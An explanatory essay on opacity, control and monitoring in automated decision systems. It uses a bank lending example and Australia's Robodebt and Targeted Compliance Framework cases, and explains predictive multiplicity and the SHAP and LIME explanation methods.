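# Opacity in automated decision systems, and how people control and monitor them from design to use

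## What is an automated decision system, and when is it opaque?

An automated decision system consists of software that makes or largely determines decisions about people, and the data, staff and procedures around that software. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse credit, employers to sift job applications, and some American courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Some systems act without human intervention, while others give a score or recommendation to a staff member, who makes the final decision. Castelluccia and Le Métayer (2019) count both kinds as decision systems in *Understanding algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the European Parliament.

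A programmer can write the software's rules by hand ("refuse anyone with an unpaid court judgment"), or a computer can derive them from records of past cases, which is called machine learning. Either way, the people affected by a decision, and often the people who run the system, may be unable to find out how or why it reached a given output. This inability is called opacity, and it has several causes, some much older than machine learning. A system can be opaque to one person but not to another.

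### A bank that learns from past repayments

Suppose a bank wants software to handle its personal loans. For everyone who borrowed in the past ten years, it has records of income, age, address, card transactions and the loan's outcome. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a governance guide from the Gradient Institute in Australia, uses nearly the same case as a template, because only the data and the objective change when an organisation moves from loans to another decision.

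The developers first give each past borrower a label, which is the outcome they want the computer to predict, here "repaid" or "defaulted". In training, the computer starts from a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. It predicts an outcome for each past borrower, compares the prediction with the label, and adjusts the parameters so that its predictions fit the labels better. A small formula may have a dozen parameters, while a large neural network may have many millions. When training ends, the bank has a model, which is the part of the system that uses rules learned from data to turn an applicant's details into an output. The output here is a score, the estimated probability that the applicant will repay.

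To turn a score into a decision, the bank sets a threshold and lends to applicants who score above it. Suppose the bank earns £1,000 in interest on a typical loan if the customer repays and loses £5,000 if the customer defaults. Lending to someone whose probability of repaying is *p* then earns the bank an average of 1,000*p* − 5,000(1 − *p*) pounds, which is positive only when *p* is above 5/6, or about 0.83. If the bank comes to expect a loss of £9,000 on each default, the break-even point rises to 0.90. An applicant with a score of 0.85 would get the loan under the lower threshold but not under the higher one, even though the model is the same.

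The model is only one part of the system. The rest includes the threshold, the application form, the staff who may overrule the score, the letter sent afterwards and any complaints procedure. Someone who wants to know why a bank refused them a loan may need to know about any of these.

### Who decides what, from framing to retirement

A system passes through a series of stages, its life cycle, and different people take the decisions at each.

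The first stage is framing the problem. The bank's board sets a strategy, and its managers turn that into an objective for the system. "Lend profitably" is too vague for a computer, so somebody has to decide whether to measure profit over this year or the next decade, and whether turning away a good customer counts as a loss. Next, developers choose the records and define the label, for example by deciding whether a borrower who paid four months late counts as having defaulted. The records cover only people the bank lent to, so nobody knows how the people it turned away would have behaved.

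Training differs from every other stage because no person writes the rule it produces. Zednik (2019) explains in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers choose the type of model, the learning algorithm and the data, but typically not the final parameter values, and to that extent they do not decide how the model solves the problem. Zednik sees this as an advantage as well as a drawback, because training can find subtle solutions that a programmer would probably have missed.

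Before launch, the developers test the model on records of past borrowers that they kept out of the training data, and count its mistakes. Managers and the risk department decide how many mistakes are tolerable and whether the bank would rather refuse good customers or accept bad ones. At deployment, the managers set the threshold, decide which applications go through the system, and say when a loan officer may overrule it. Risk staff and auditors then monitor the system by comparing its scores with what borrowers later did, using measures that someone at the bank chose.

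Eventually the bank's developers retrain the model on newer records, and the same applicant may get a different score in June than she would have in May. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) treats this kind of updating as a source of opacity in its own right. A loan officer who had learned where the old version tended to go wrong has to start again with the new one. When the system is retired, managers decide when to switch it off and how long to keep the records that a refused applicant might need for an appeal. Few projects go through these stages in order. Developers go back to the data after a bad test result, and managers may reconsider the objective after a bad year of defaults.

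### Secrecy, skill and scale

Discussions of opacity usually start with Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), which examines systems that classify and rank people or messages, such as credit scoring, fraud detection and spam filters. Burrell distinguishes three forms of opacity by their causes.

One kind of opacity is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. A bank may keep its scoring rule secret, perhaps to protect a trade secret or to stop applicants from gaming the form. Another kind comes from a lack of technical skill, since very few customers would understand the bank's source code even if they were given it. The last kind arises from how machine-learning algorithms work and the scale at which they have to run to be useful. Zednik points out that even for someone who knows the value of every parameter, following one applicant's details through to a score is close to impossible,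 because the values interact in non-linear ways. Many neural networks also learn abstract features of their data that do not correspond to any single parameter, so inspecting the parameters one at a time would not reveal those features.

Each form of opacity calls for a different remedy. Disclosure ends secrecy, and an expert who reads the code for the customer makes up for the customer's lack of skill, but neither remedy does much about opacity caused by scale.

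A system's complexity is therefore a poor guide to its opacity. Suppose that before it had any model, the bank used a single hand-written rule: refuse anyone who has lived at their current address for less than two years. If the bank never discloses this rule, a refused applicant who has just moved house can't tell why she was refused, and may spend a year improving her savings record to no purpose. Another bank could train a large neural network and publish everything about it, including the code, parameters and training data, yet its skilled developers may still be unable to explain why a particular applicant scored 0.81. Castelluccia and Le Métayer use "transparency" for the availability of a system's code, documentation, parameters and training data, and "explainability" for the availability of explanations beyond that material, whether an analyst works them out afterwards or the designers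 build the system to supply them. By these definitions, the published network is transparent but not explainable.

### Opaque to whom?

Zednik takes a definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who wrote about computer simulations in physics and biology. On this definition, a system is opaque only to a particular person at a particular time, when that person does not know all the elements of the system that matter for explaining what it does. Which elements matter varies with the person's job. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) makes the idea more practical by tying it to causes. A system is opaque to someone to the extent that they cannot grasp what caused its outcomes and how the outcomes would have changed had the causes been different. Opacity is therefore a matter of degree, since a person can know some of the causes and not others. A person can also grasp a cause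 without knowing the machinery behind it, just as anyone can understand that turning the knob makes the radio louder without knowing any electronics.

The bank's system is usually completely opaque to the applicant, who knows only what she typed into the form and what answer came back. *Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) notes that the bank may tell her only that "the system has decided", even where it could find out the reasons. Müller calls this "shallow" opacity. It is a matter of power, because the institution has the knowledge or could get it, and the customer does not. This kind of opacity does not depend on artificial intelligence, and the secret two-year rule is an example. On Vaassen's account, the applicant lacks knowledge that she could act on. If she knew that she had been rejected for a short credit history, she could predict how similar lenders would treat her and do something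 about it.

The loan officer sees more of the system but often understands little more of the decision. To do her job, she needs to know what to enter in the income, date-of-birth and address fields, and which output is the risk estimate that the next colleague needs. As Zednik points out, this is enough to operate the system, but not to answer a customer who asks why a decision was made.

Unlike either of them, her manager knows what the system is for, where the threshold lies and why, and how many loans went bad last quarter. But the manager does not know the rules the model uses to score people. Before automation, the bank's management would have written those rules. Caetano and colleagues treat this as a loss of both control and the means to monitor.

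With the right powers, an auditor from the bank or a regulator can obtain the design documents, the test results and the full record of decisions, and can see a pattern across fifty thousand applications that no single applicant or loan officer could notice. Without those powers, the auditor knows about as much as the applicant. Even with them, auditors are used to asking staff why they decided as they did, and Caetano and colleagues warn that there may be no good equivalent for a system that keeps no record of its reasons.

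Developers have the skill to read the whole system, and none of it is secret from them. They can normally look up every parameter, yet Zednik observes that they are often the first to call for further explanation, because they need to show that the model does what it should or repair it when it does not. Andrada, Clowes and Smart likewise note in *Varieties of Transparency* that designers may be unsure how certain outputs come about, but add that this does not excuse them from disclosing what they do know.

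Müller calls opacity that extends to experts "standard" and reserves "deep" for cases where no analyst could ever find out. The two are hard to separate in his text, because he says that standard opacity also concerns what experts can know even after research. Humphreys also allowed for systems that are impossible for a given person to understand, but as Zednik reads him, the impossibility is practical and depends on that person's time, money and computing power. This seems a safer way to describe the limit. A claim that nobody can understand a certain model is then a claim about current tools, and better tools may overturn it.

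A fair objection is that people are opaque too. Vaassen reports Zerilli and colleagues' argument that we rely on judges and committees without knowing in any depth how their brains work, so demanding more of software would be a double standard. If a hiring committee says that a candidate's references were unconvincing, most of us accept that as a reason. The comparison shows that nobody needs the value of every parameter, but it doesn't show that a score alone is enough, because the candidate can learn what to fix from the committee's reason.

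### Kroll's objection

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues that calling software a black box excuses the people responsible for it. Software is designed. When a bank installs a lending system, somebody there has decided that it needs one, had at least a rough idea of what it must do, picked one method over others and judged the result fit for use. Outsiders can question each of these judgements by asking who set the requirements, which alternatives the bank considered and why it rejected them, and how it knows that the running system meets the requirements. If the bank cannot answer, Kroll blames its use of an inadequate tool, which he would call malpractice, rather than anything mysterious about the technology.

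Kroll pairs this study of a system's design with a study of its behaviour, which measures inputs, outputs and what happens to people afterwards. Together they can answer many questions about a system without anyone tracing the calculations inside the model. He gives the example of a credit model that picks up on the quality of borrowers' clothes. Good clothes may well correlate with high income and therefore with repayment, but they don't make anyone creditworthy, and borrowers could easily dress better to get a loan. A reviewer who discovers that the model relies on clothing should reject it, however strong the correlation and however obscure the rest of the model.

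This argument is persuasive about responsibility. If managers chose the objective, the label and the threshold, they can't blame obscure parameters for not knowing what the bank set out to do or how often it went wrong. Kroll is less convincing on whether outsiders can get this information. He writes that information about design decisions is always available, but also that the people who need it for review generally cannot get it. He adds that poorly documented development is remarkably common, and that the fast, iterative methods now usual in the software industry leave fewer fixed points for reviewing the work. Outsiders can therefore inspect the records only if the developers kept them and the bank hands them over.

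Kroll's larger concession is that the mechanisms of learned models are usually hard to understand, and that it is hard to tell why an advertising system showed a particular person a particular ad at a particular moment. He regards this as a design choice, and not a very important one. In his view, explanations can be plausible but wrong, and an individual right to explanation does nothing about unfairness between groups, which careful validation of the whole system might catch.

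He is surely right about group effects, since no single refusal, however well explained, reveals a pattern of discrimination. An auditor with complete access could tell the applicant who scored 0.81 what the bank counts as a default, which years of lending the model learned from, that the threshold is 0.83 and how the model performed in testing. But even if all of this were true and reflected well on the bank, she would still not know whether her income, her address or some oddity in her card payments left her 0.02 short, or what to change before she applies again. Vaassen argues that this harms her even if the system is reliable and fair, because she cannot plan her life around a decision whose causes she cannot see. The design file does not contain the answer, so someone would have to get it from the model by testing how the score responds to changes in her details or by examining its internal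 workings.

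## Why does removing people from a decision make it harder to see?

A bank can lose sight of its own lending decisions even without using a learned model. Suppose it has only the hand-written rule against applicants with under two years at their address, and a loan officer applies it in person. A nurse who has just moved to town to work at the new hospital comes in. The officer can see that whoever wrote the rule was not thinking of nurses, and she can make an exception or pass the case to her manager. If six more nurses come in that month, she will probably mention it at a meeting. A year later, an auditor can ask her why the branch refused one of them.

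Now suppose the bank moves the same rule to its website. The rule is no more complicated than before, but the online form has no box for the reason someone moved, so the software treats the nurse like everybody else. The other six close the page and try another lender, so nobody at the bank hears about them. The auditor finds only an address, a date and the word "refused".

The bank could restore what it has lost by adding the missing box, a way to reach a member of staff, a log of the rule behind each refusal and a monthly breakdown of refusals by occupation. But somebody has to think of each of these in advance and pay for it. The loan officer supplied them all in the course of her job, so a bank that replaces her may not notice they are gone.

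### Authority from the board to the front line

Caetano and colleagues describe how authority usually passes through an organisation. The board sets strategy and broad policies, and delegates the rest to managers. The managers write detailed rules and delegate the work to front-line staff, who have discretion to decide cases that the rules don't cover or leave unclear. Any of these people can make mistakes, so many organisations rely on "three lines of defence". The business unit manages its own risks, a separate risk and compliance team checks that staff follow the rules and use their discretion reasonably, and internal auditors report directly to the board on whether management is doing what the board wanted.

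This arrangement assumes that front-line workers understand instructions and can answer questions. When machines replace them, managers give their objectives to developers, who build a system that makes the decisions.

Caetano and colleagues use "control" to mean management's power to delegate and instruct, and "control gap" to mean a loss of that power. When a decision is automated, a manager who used to tell experienced staff to be sensible about late payers has to state an objective precisely to developers whose work she may not understand. The developers are often generalists who have never dealt with a customer, and may misread the jargon of the business. Front-line staff sometimes decide that a standard procedure is plainly wrong for a case and depart from it without asking. Once the system is running, nobody who deals with the customer has any discretion to do this. Caetano and colleagues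 accept that such freedom can cause problems, but it also limits the damage that a badly drafted rule can do.

Monitoring is how managers and the board learn what their subordinates are doing, and a monitoring gap is a loss of that knowledge. Any software can cause this loss, not only learned models. Customers who get an outrageous decision from a member of staff tend to tell that person so, and a competent manager soon hears about it. They may not bother to complain to a machine, because they don't expect it to change. Staff can also recognise an unlawful instruction and blow the whistle, whereas software will carry it out unless its developers have built in the legal limits.

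Caetano and colleagues argue from case studies and do not measure how common or large these gaps are. Two Australian welfare systems are good tests of the idea because both ran on rules that people had written.

### Robodebt

Australians who receive unemployment and similar benefits have to report their earnings, and their benefit for each fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The benefits agency, Centrelink, had long compared these reports with tax office data to find people it might have overpaid. Until 2015, it treated a discrepancy only as a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed a portion of the discrepancies and gathered more material until they were satisfied that there had been an overpayment, as the law required.

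The system that the federal government introduced in 2015, known as Robodebt, left out that step. A mismatch triggered a letter to the recipient, and if they did not reply, the system raised a debt. To compare annual tax data with fortnightly benefits, it treated income as if people had earned it evenly over the year.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then lost her job and received benefit for the second half. She correctly reported earning nothing in each of those 13 fortnights. The averaging rule divides A$26,000 by 26 fortnights and gives A$1,000 for each, including the 13 when she had no work. Assume for simplicity that her benefit was A$500 a fortnight and that recipients lose 50 cents of benefit for each dollar they earn. At A$1,000 a fortnight she would have been entitled to nothing, so she appears to owe all 13 payments, or A$6,500,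 when she actually owes nothing.

Anyone can follow this calculation, and a member of staff who asked for her payslips would have seen the mistake in minutes. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady pay, and it did the most harm to people with irregular work, many of whom were already disadvantaged. Caetano and colleagues report that the errors caused thousands of people distress, financial hardship and mental health problems. After a class action, the government accepted that debts based purely on data-matching were invalid. It agreed to repay more than A$750 million it had unlawfully recovered, pay compensation, and cancel over A$1.7 billion in outstanding debts.

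A Royal Commission, Australia's most formal kind of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023 and made 57 recommendations. The commission found that automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did" (quoted in Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2025, *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*). The same passage presents the scheme as an example of what can happen when designers lack care and skill, and when officials suppress concerns and ignore the technology's consequences.

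If officials suppressed concerns, somebody must have raised them. Caetano and colleagues also note that the averaging assumption was known to be often wrong. Taking staff out of the process meant that nobody looked at the individual case and saw that the debt was false, but it did not hide the general flaw from the government. The government had people who could have told it about the flaw but, on the commission's account, it did not want to hear.

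### The Targeted Compliance Framework

Two months after the Royal Commission reported, lawyers advising the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) on a separate matter noticed that the government might be cancelling other people's benefits unlawfully. The cancellations came from the Targeted Compliance Framework, which the government introduced in July 2018 to penalise job seekers who repeatedly miss compulsory tasks such as job searches and appointments. DEWR sets the policy, Services Australia decides whether to cut payments, and a largely automated computer system supports the whole process.

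Job seekers collect a demerit for each task they miss without a valid reason. After five demerits, and two checks on whether they are capable of meeting their requirements, they enter a "penalty zone". In this zone, they lose one week's payment for the first failure without a reasonable excuse and two weeks' payment for the second. A third cancels the payment, and they must wait four weeks and apply again. The usual payment is already below the poverty line, and the Ombudsman says the effect of cancelling it could be catastrophic.

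Until April 2022, the law required officials at that last stage to apply the penalty if they found that a person had persistently failed to meet the requirements and had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed the law's "must" to "may", so officials also had to decide whether cancellation was an appropriate response to the person's failure. The government's explanatory notes on the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

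Nobody changed the software after the law changed. An official at Services Australia considered the excuse and, if it was not good enough, recorded the failure. The system then cancelled the payment immediately. The Ombudsman found that the system constrained officials from using their new discretion, and that the officials never considered it. A person therefore took part in each of these decisions, but decided only whether the excuse was good enough, as under the old law. Like other reviewers who cannot override a tool, the official had no control over whether the payment was then cancelled.

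The records of how this happened point to control gaps. DEWR's policy team, which had asked for the amendment, believed it would bring the law into line with existing practice without requiring any process to change. The team assumed that the department's lawyers knew how much of the process was automatic. The lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording meant, and later told the Ombudsman that they had never designed the amendment to support automated decisions. In April 2021, while the bill was still in draft, Services Australia asked what removing "must" would do and said a meeting to discuss its questions was "critically important". After the meeting, DEWR replied that it did not expect any changes to policies or processes. The Ombudsman saw no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again.

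DEWR and Services Australia both had quality assurance staff, but none of them noticed the problem in the 17 months before the outside lawyers raised it. DEWR tested its software against the department's own business rules, and the Ombudsman could not establish that anyone tested it against the Act. Services Australia did check whether decisions had support in legislation, but its staff assumed the automatic cancellations were lawful, so these were unlikely to stand out.

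The discovery did not stop the cancellations either. DEWR took almost six weeks to seek formal advice and received a draft in March 2024, but paused this type of cancellation only on 4 July, almost ten months after the first warning. It made no public announcement at the time. The Ombudsman accepts that the department's duty to act in September 2023 is unclear, but considers that it knew enough by March 2024, and that by continuing the cancellations it passed the risk of its own mistake to job seekers. On 27 November 2024 the department briefed the Ombudsman's office and gave a similar briefing to the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), a welfare body, which demanded action from the minister in *Immediate Action in response to potential illegality of Targeted Compliance Framework* (2024).

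By then 964 people had lost their payments under the unlawful process. In September 2024 DEWR also paused cancellations under a separate power, which it used against people whose payments were suspended and who did not get back in touch with employment services within four weeks. Despite management's clear order to stop, the system cancelled the payments of another 45 people, which shows a gap in control. DEWR blamed errors in its internal processes and brought in daily manual checks.

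### From the statute to the code

DEWR hired the consulting firm Deloitte to examine the system. *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) reports that Deloitte found no documented way of tracing the system's rules back to the law. To check a cancellation rule, a reviewer would want to trace the section of the Act to the policy that interprets it, the business rule that puts the policy into practice, and the code that applies the rule. With those links documented, staff can respond to a change from "must" to "may" in the Act by going directly to the code they have to rewrite. DEWR's list of business rules did not accurately represent the law, and it mixed rules about job seekers with rules that kept the software running.

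Deloitte traced some of the disorder to years of hurried changes. The original designers intended programmers to change the system through a central set of rules, but programmers often wrote fixes directly into the code, until it contained thousands of lines that duplicated or contradicted one another. The department had no dedicated maintenance budget, although Deloitte thought this explained only part of the decline. Deloitte also found no evidence that the system had ever had a function for exercising discretion, or that anyone had switched one off. The system was not set up to take account of signs of vulnerability, such as homelessness, that a member of staff might well notice in conversation.

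Deloitte also examined three incidents that DEWR had called "IT defects", which together affected at least 1,326 people. In two of them, the code did what its designers had specified in 2018, but the designers had translated policy into logic incorrectly. The department introduced the third error while repairing the first. Deloitte observed that these findings made the software look more stable but its decisions less trustworthy. Testing whether code runs as designed does not catch this kind of design error, because code that correctly implements a wrong rule still passes.

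Knowledge of the errors was slow to reach the people responsible for the penalties. According to the Ombudsman's chronology, DEWR's IT staff found the first of these errors in the code in April 2020, but the programme assurance staff did not discover that job seekers had been wrongly penalised until July 2023.

Deloitte concluded that it could not assure the integrity of the system's decisions. DEWR replaced Deloitte's June 2025 statement with an updated version that September, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). In its response to the Ombudsman, the department acknowledged its critics' main point, that both the 2018 launch and the 2022 changes had failed to build the law sufficiently into decision-making and the IT system.

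### Penalties resume

DEWR restarted two of the framework's powers on 26 October 2026 (The Point, *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards*, 2026). The department can again suspend payments to people who refuse suitable work, and cancel payments to people who do not reconnect with employment services within four weeks. The second power is the one the system had kept using against the 45 people. The power behind the 964 cancellations remains on hold. In August, the department's secretary, Simon Duggan, said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that he expected it to return in the first quarter of 2027. He also said that the government had committed to human involvement in key parts of the process and to using discretion where the law requires it.

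Welfare groups want the government to abolish the framework. In their joint statement, the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), they argue that DEWR has not shown how its new processes prevent unlawful decisions. One signatory, Economic Justice Australia, estimates from its own analysis that about 310,000 people had their payments cancelled illegally. The official figure of 964 is far lower, but it covers only one power, so the two may not be comparable.

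The groups have a stronger case when they point to a missing safeguard. The 2022 Act that introduced the discretion also required DEWR's secretary to set up a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on fairness, transparency and privacy for job seekers who deal with the government online. DEWR did not release a draft for public consultation until 2026, and was still considering the responses when the penalties resumed. Duggan had promised to restart the paused powers only once he was satisfied that the systems and processes would comply with the law. Job seekers have to rely on his judgment until someone outside the department can test the new process.

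### Are human decisions any easier to see?

One objection is that this account flatters people. Officials get tired, favour applicants who resemble them and give reasons that they thought of afterwards. Caetano and colleagues concede that human decisions are often biased and inconsistent, with different officials deciding the same case differently. They add that an organisation that does not measure these faults may be "in the dark" about the quality of its decisions. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and three co-authors go further. They argue that people who discriminate can hide their motives or be unaware of them, whereas an investigator can examine an algorithm's objective and the data its developers used, and can run it again with different inputs.

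The Australian cases support much of this. An auditor could run the Robodebt calculation on two people who each earned A$26,000 in a year, one evenly across the year and the other in six months. The averaging rule would assign both of them A$1,000 a fortnight. This test would take a few minutes and prove that the calculation ignores the timing of income, on which the benefit depends. Nobody could test several hundred staff as cleanly, because they would remember earlier cases and might behave better while someone was watching.

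The human side of the Targeted Compliance Framework was also harder to reconstruct than the software. In 2025 Deloitte could still establish from the code how the 2018 design treated people. But when the Ombudsman asked how Services Australia had concluded in 2021 that the new discretion would not affect its processes, the agency could not produce a record of its reasoning. The only evidence was an email from the other department. Restoring staff to the final step in 2022 might not have helped either, because DEWR did not think anything had changed and might well have told them to keep cancelling.

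But being able to rerun software is little use unless the organisation has kept the inputs and the exact version that produced the decision, which is difficult when programmers keep patching it and nobody records the changes. The auditor also needs something independent to compare the result with. If she reruns a Robodebt case with the same figures, she gets the same false debt, and she can find out that it is false only by checking the payslips or the statute. For the cancellations, the standard was the amended Act, but no documentation linked the Act to the code, so even DEWR's own testers were checking against something else.

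Somebody must also have the access, the independence and a reason to look. DEWR could have compared its software with the Act at any time after April 2022, but the fault was discovered through outside lawyers' work on something else. A front-line official with a real choice to make would at least have had to consider the question each time she dealt with a third failure. She might have decided badly, but the job seeker could have argued with her, and a colleague might have decided differently. Such inconsistency is a fault in a benefits office, but it can also alert a manager to a problem with a rule. Software that applies a mistaken rule to everyone gives no such warning, though its uniformity makes the people affected much easier to trace once somebody finds the mistake.

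Finally, whoever finds a fault needs the power to stop the system. Kleinberg and his co-authors argue for algorithms on the condition that regulation forces organisations to keep records and open them to scrutiny. But DEWR had draft legal advice for months before it paused the type of cancellation applied to the 964 people, so better records alone would not have protected those who lost their payments in the meantime.

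## Why are complex models hard to explain, and how far do explanations help?

Anyone who read the averaging rule behind Robodebt could see what it did and, with a little thought, what was wrong with it. A learned model may contain no rule that a reader can check in this way. Suppose a bank's model estimates the risk that an applicant will default from just two facts about her, and gives these results:

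| | No past default | Past default |
|---|---|---|
| Normal income | 10% | 30% |
| Low income | 20% | 60% |

Low income adds 10 points to the risk of a person with a clean record, but 30 points to the risk of a person who has defaulted before. How much low income matters therefore depends on the person's record. If the two effects added up, a person with a low income and a past default would have a risk of 40%, made up of the 10% that everyone starts with, 10 points for low income and 20 for the default. The model gives 60%, and the other 20 points come from what statisticians call an interaction between the two.

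A loan officer could memorize this table. But thirty yes-or-no facts have more than a billion combinations, and a model that uses card transactions may have thousands of inputs, most of them amounts and dates. No one at the bank chose to make low income count three times as much after a default, and the developers may not know about that pattern until they look.

### Changing one part changes the others

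Engineers usually keep software manageable by dividing it into parts that they can repair separately. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues draw on their work at Google to explain why this is difficult with learned models. The weight that training gives each input depends on all the other inputs, so adding, removing or altering one may change the weights of the rest. Sculley and colleagues call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and say it also applies to data selection and the settings of the learning algorithm.

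Correcting an error in a model's input data can make its decisions worse. For example, the bank's model might take its income figures from another team's software, which has always estimated them 10% too low. In training, a borrower who earned £30,000 appeared as £27,000, so the model learned to score applicants listed at £27,000 as if they earned £30,000. Once the other team corrects the mistake, an applicant who really earns £27,000 appears as £27,000 and gets a score that is too generous. The bank then makes worse loans, even though nobody has changed the lending model. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of such an input until someone has tested the new version, but the copy may go out of date and somebody has to maintain it.

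They also describe "correction cascades". The bank wants a model for small-business loans, and the quickest way is to train a small model that adjusts the personal-loan score. A third model, for farmers, then adjusts the second. Eventually, improving the first model makes the other two worse, so nobody dares to improve it. Other teams may also start using a score without telling its developers, for example to decide which late payers to phone. A customer who asks why the bank keeps calling her would then need an explanation that covers two or three models, and the staff who answer her may know about only one.

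### Equally good models, different answers

Even a complete account of how a model works doesn't explain why a bank chose it over an equally good one. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) study cases in which models perform almost equally well but make conflicting predictions about the same people, which they call predictive multiplicity.

Their smallest example has 100 people and two yes-or-no facts about each. The outcome happens to the 50 people for whom exactly one fact is true, and not to the 25 with neither or the 25 with both. A linear model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input, cannot represent this interaction, so it can get at most three of the four groups right. Four linear models do this, each wrong about a different group of 25. All four are 75% accurate, yet any two of them disagree about 50 people, and for each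 of the 100 people, one model's prediction differs from that of the other three.

Much the same can happen with real data. Marx and colleagues used data on American defendants whom courts had scored with COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. They found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but made conflicting predictions for more than 17% of the people. For 44%, the prediction depended on which model within that margin was chosen.

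Accuracy limits how often two models can disagree. If they give opposite yes-or-no predictions for a person, one of them must be wrong, so their disagreements can't outnumber their combined errors. When the best model is wrong about 10% of people and its rival about 11%, they can disagree about at most 21%. This may be why more complex models sometimes disagree less. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical prediction, found that models with more capacity disagreed less about individual patients because they were more accurate. The linear models in the COMPAS test also disagreed, so multiplicity does not require complexity.

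Two models can also make all the same yes-or-no predictions but give different estimates of a person's risk. In an example from *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), one such model puts a person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. That difference would matter to a borrower whose interest rate depends on her risk score.

The refused applicant who scored 0.81 might therefore have cleared the threshold on another model that the bank had no good reason to reject. An explanation that pointed to her card payments could accurately describe the model in use but still mislead her about why she was refused. Marx and colleagues want developers to report multiplicity as routinely as test errors, and say that the people affected should be able to contest the prediction. For some of these people, it may be best to ignore the prediction.

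### Shapley values

Most explanation methods leave the model as it is and summarise how it treated one case. Feature attribution methods do this by giving each input a number for its contribution to the score. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the best-known of them, SHAP. It uses a formula from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides the winnings of a team among its players:

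φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of input *i*, and M is the number of inputs. The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out *i*, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are present, so the second bracket is the change in output when *i* is added to S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*. So φᵢ is the average change in output when *i* is added, taken over every order in which the inputs can be added one at a time.

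For the applicant with a low income and a past default, the starting point is a person with neither, whose risk is 10%. The two factors can be added in either order, and each order gets a weight of one half. Low income raises the risk from 10% to 20% if it is added first, and from 30% to 60% if it is added second. Its attribution is the average of these 10-point and 30-point increases, or 20 points. The past default raises the risk by 20 points if it is added first and by 40 if it is added second, so its attribution is 30 points. Together, the two attributions account for the 50-point difference between the starting risk of 10% and the applicant's risk of 60%.

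Some methods explain a model's output as a sum of numbers, one for each input, called attributions. Lundberg and Lee showed that only one such method, Shapley values, has three desirable properties. The attributions sum to the output being explained, an absent input gets zero, and if the model changes so that an input makes at least as large a difference as before in every combination with other inputs, its attribution does not fall.

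However, these attributions do not show the interaction. The formula splits its 20 points evenly, so low income gets 10 points of its own plus 10 from the interaction, and the past default gets 20 plus 10. A second model with no interaction can have the same attributions of 20 and 30 points. Suppose its risk is 10% with neither factor, 30% with low income, 40% with a past default and 60% with both. An applicant with both factors who hears that low income added 20 points may expect a better-paid job to cut her risk from 60% to 40%. That is right for the second model, but under the first her risk would fall to 30%. If the lender accepts risks of up to 35%, the better job would get her the loan under the first model but not the second, even though the attributions are the same.

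v(S) is also hard to calculate in practice. With 30 inputs, an exact calculation needs the model's output for more than a billion sets, so software uses a sample of them. Most models also can't run without a value for every input. When income is left out, SHAP fills the gap with an average over other people's incomes, usually assuming that the inputs are independent. This can produce impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 25 years of credit history.

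Although the Shapley value is proven to be a unique solution, *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that methods differ in how they refer to the model and the data, so several Shapley values are in use. Suppose a linear model adds half a point of risk for every £1,000 less that an applicant earns. If an applicant earns £30,000 and the bank compares her with the average applicant, who earns £40,000, her income gets an attribution of 5 points. If the bank compares her with its accepted customers, who earn £50,000 on average, the attribution is 10 points. Neither figure is wrong, but she needs to know which comparison the bank made.

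### A simple model of one neighbourhood

A year before SHAP, *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, a method that imitates the complex model around a single case with a simpler one. The software makes thousands of variations on the applicant's details and scores each with the bank's model. It then fits a linear model with only a few inputs to these results, giving more weight to variations that resemble the applicant. This linear model is called a local surrogate, and its coefficients are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where L measures how badly *g* imitates the original model *f* in the neighbourhood that π defines, and Ω penalises complexity.

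The two-fact example shows how a local surrogate differs from SHAP. If nearly all the weight goes to the applicant herself and to variations that change one fact, the surrogate has to match risks of 60%, 30% and 20%. It then gives low income 30 points and the past default 40, which correctly describes how her risk would fall if either factor were removed alone. But a local surrogate can be badly wrong about people less similar to the applicant. This one gives a person with neither factor a risk of minus 10%, which is impossible.

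LIME has been useful for finding models that are right for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to distinguish messages in a Christian discussion group from those in an atheist one. It was 94% accurate on messages kept out of training, which would have persuaded many developers to use it. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which is part of the message header. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them from the atheist group, but it would be useless as a clue in messages from anywhere else.

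A developer looking for this kind of flaw does not need exact weights, because a single absurd word is enough to raise suspicion, but a refused applicant needs more precision. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, although the software can estimate how closely the surrogate matches the model. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that LIME's results are themselves uncertain, partly because the variations are sampled at random. The analyst also has to decide what counts as close. If a wider neighbourhood gave all four combinations equal weight, the surrogate for the two-fact model would again give 20 and 30 points.

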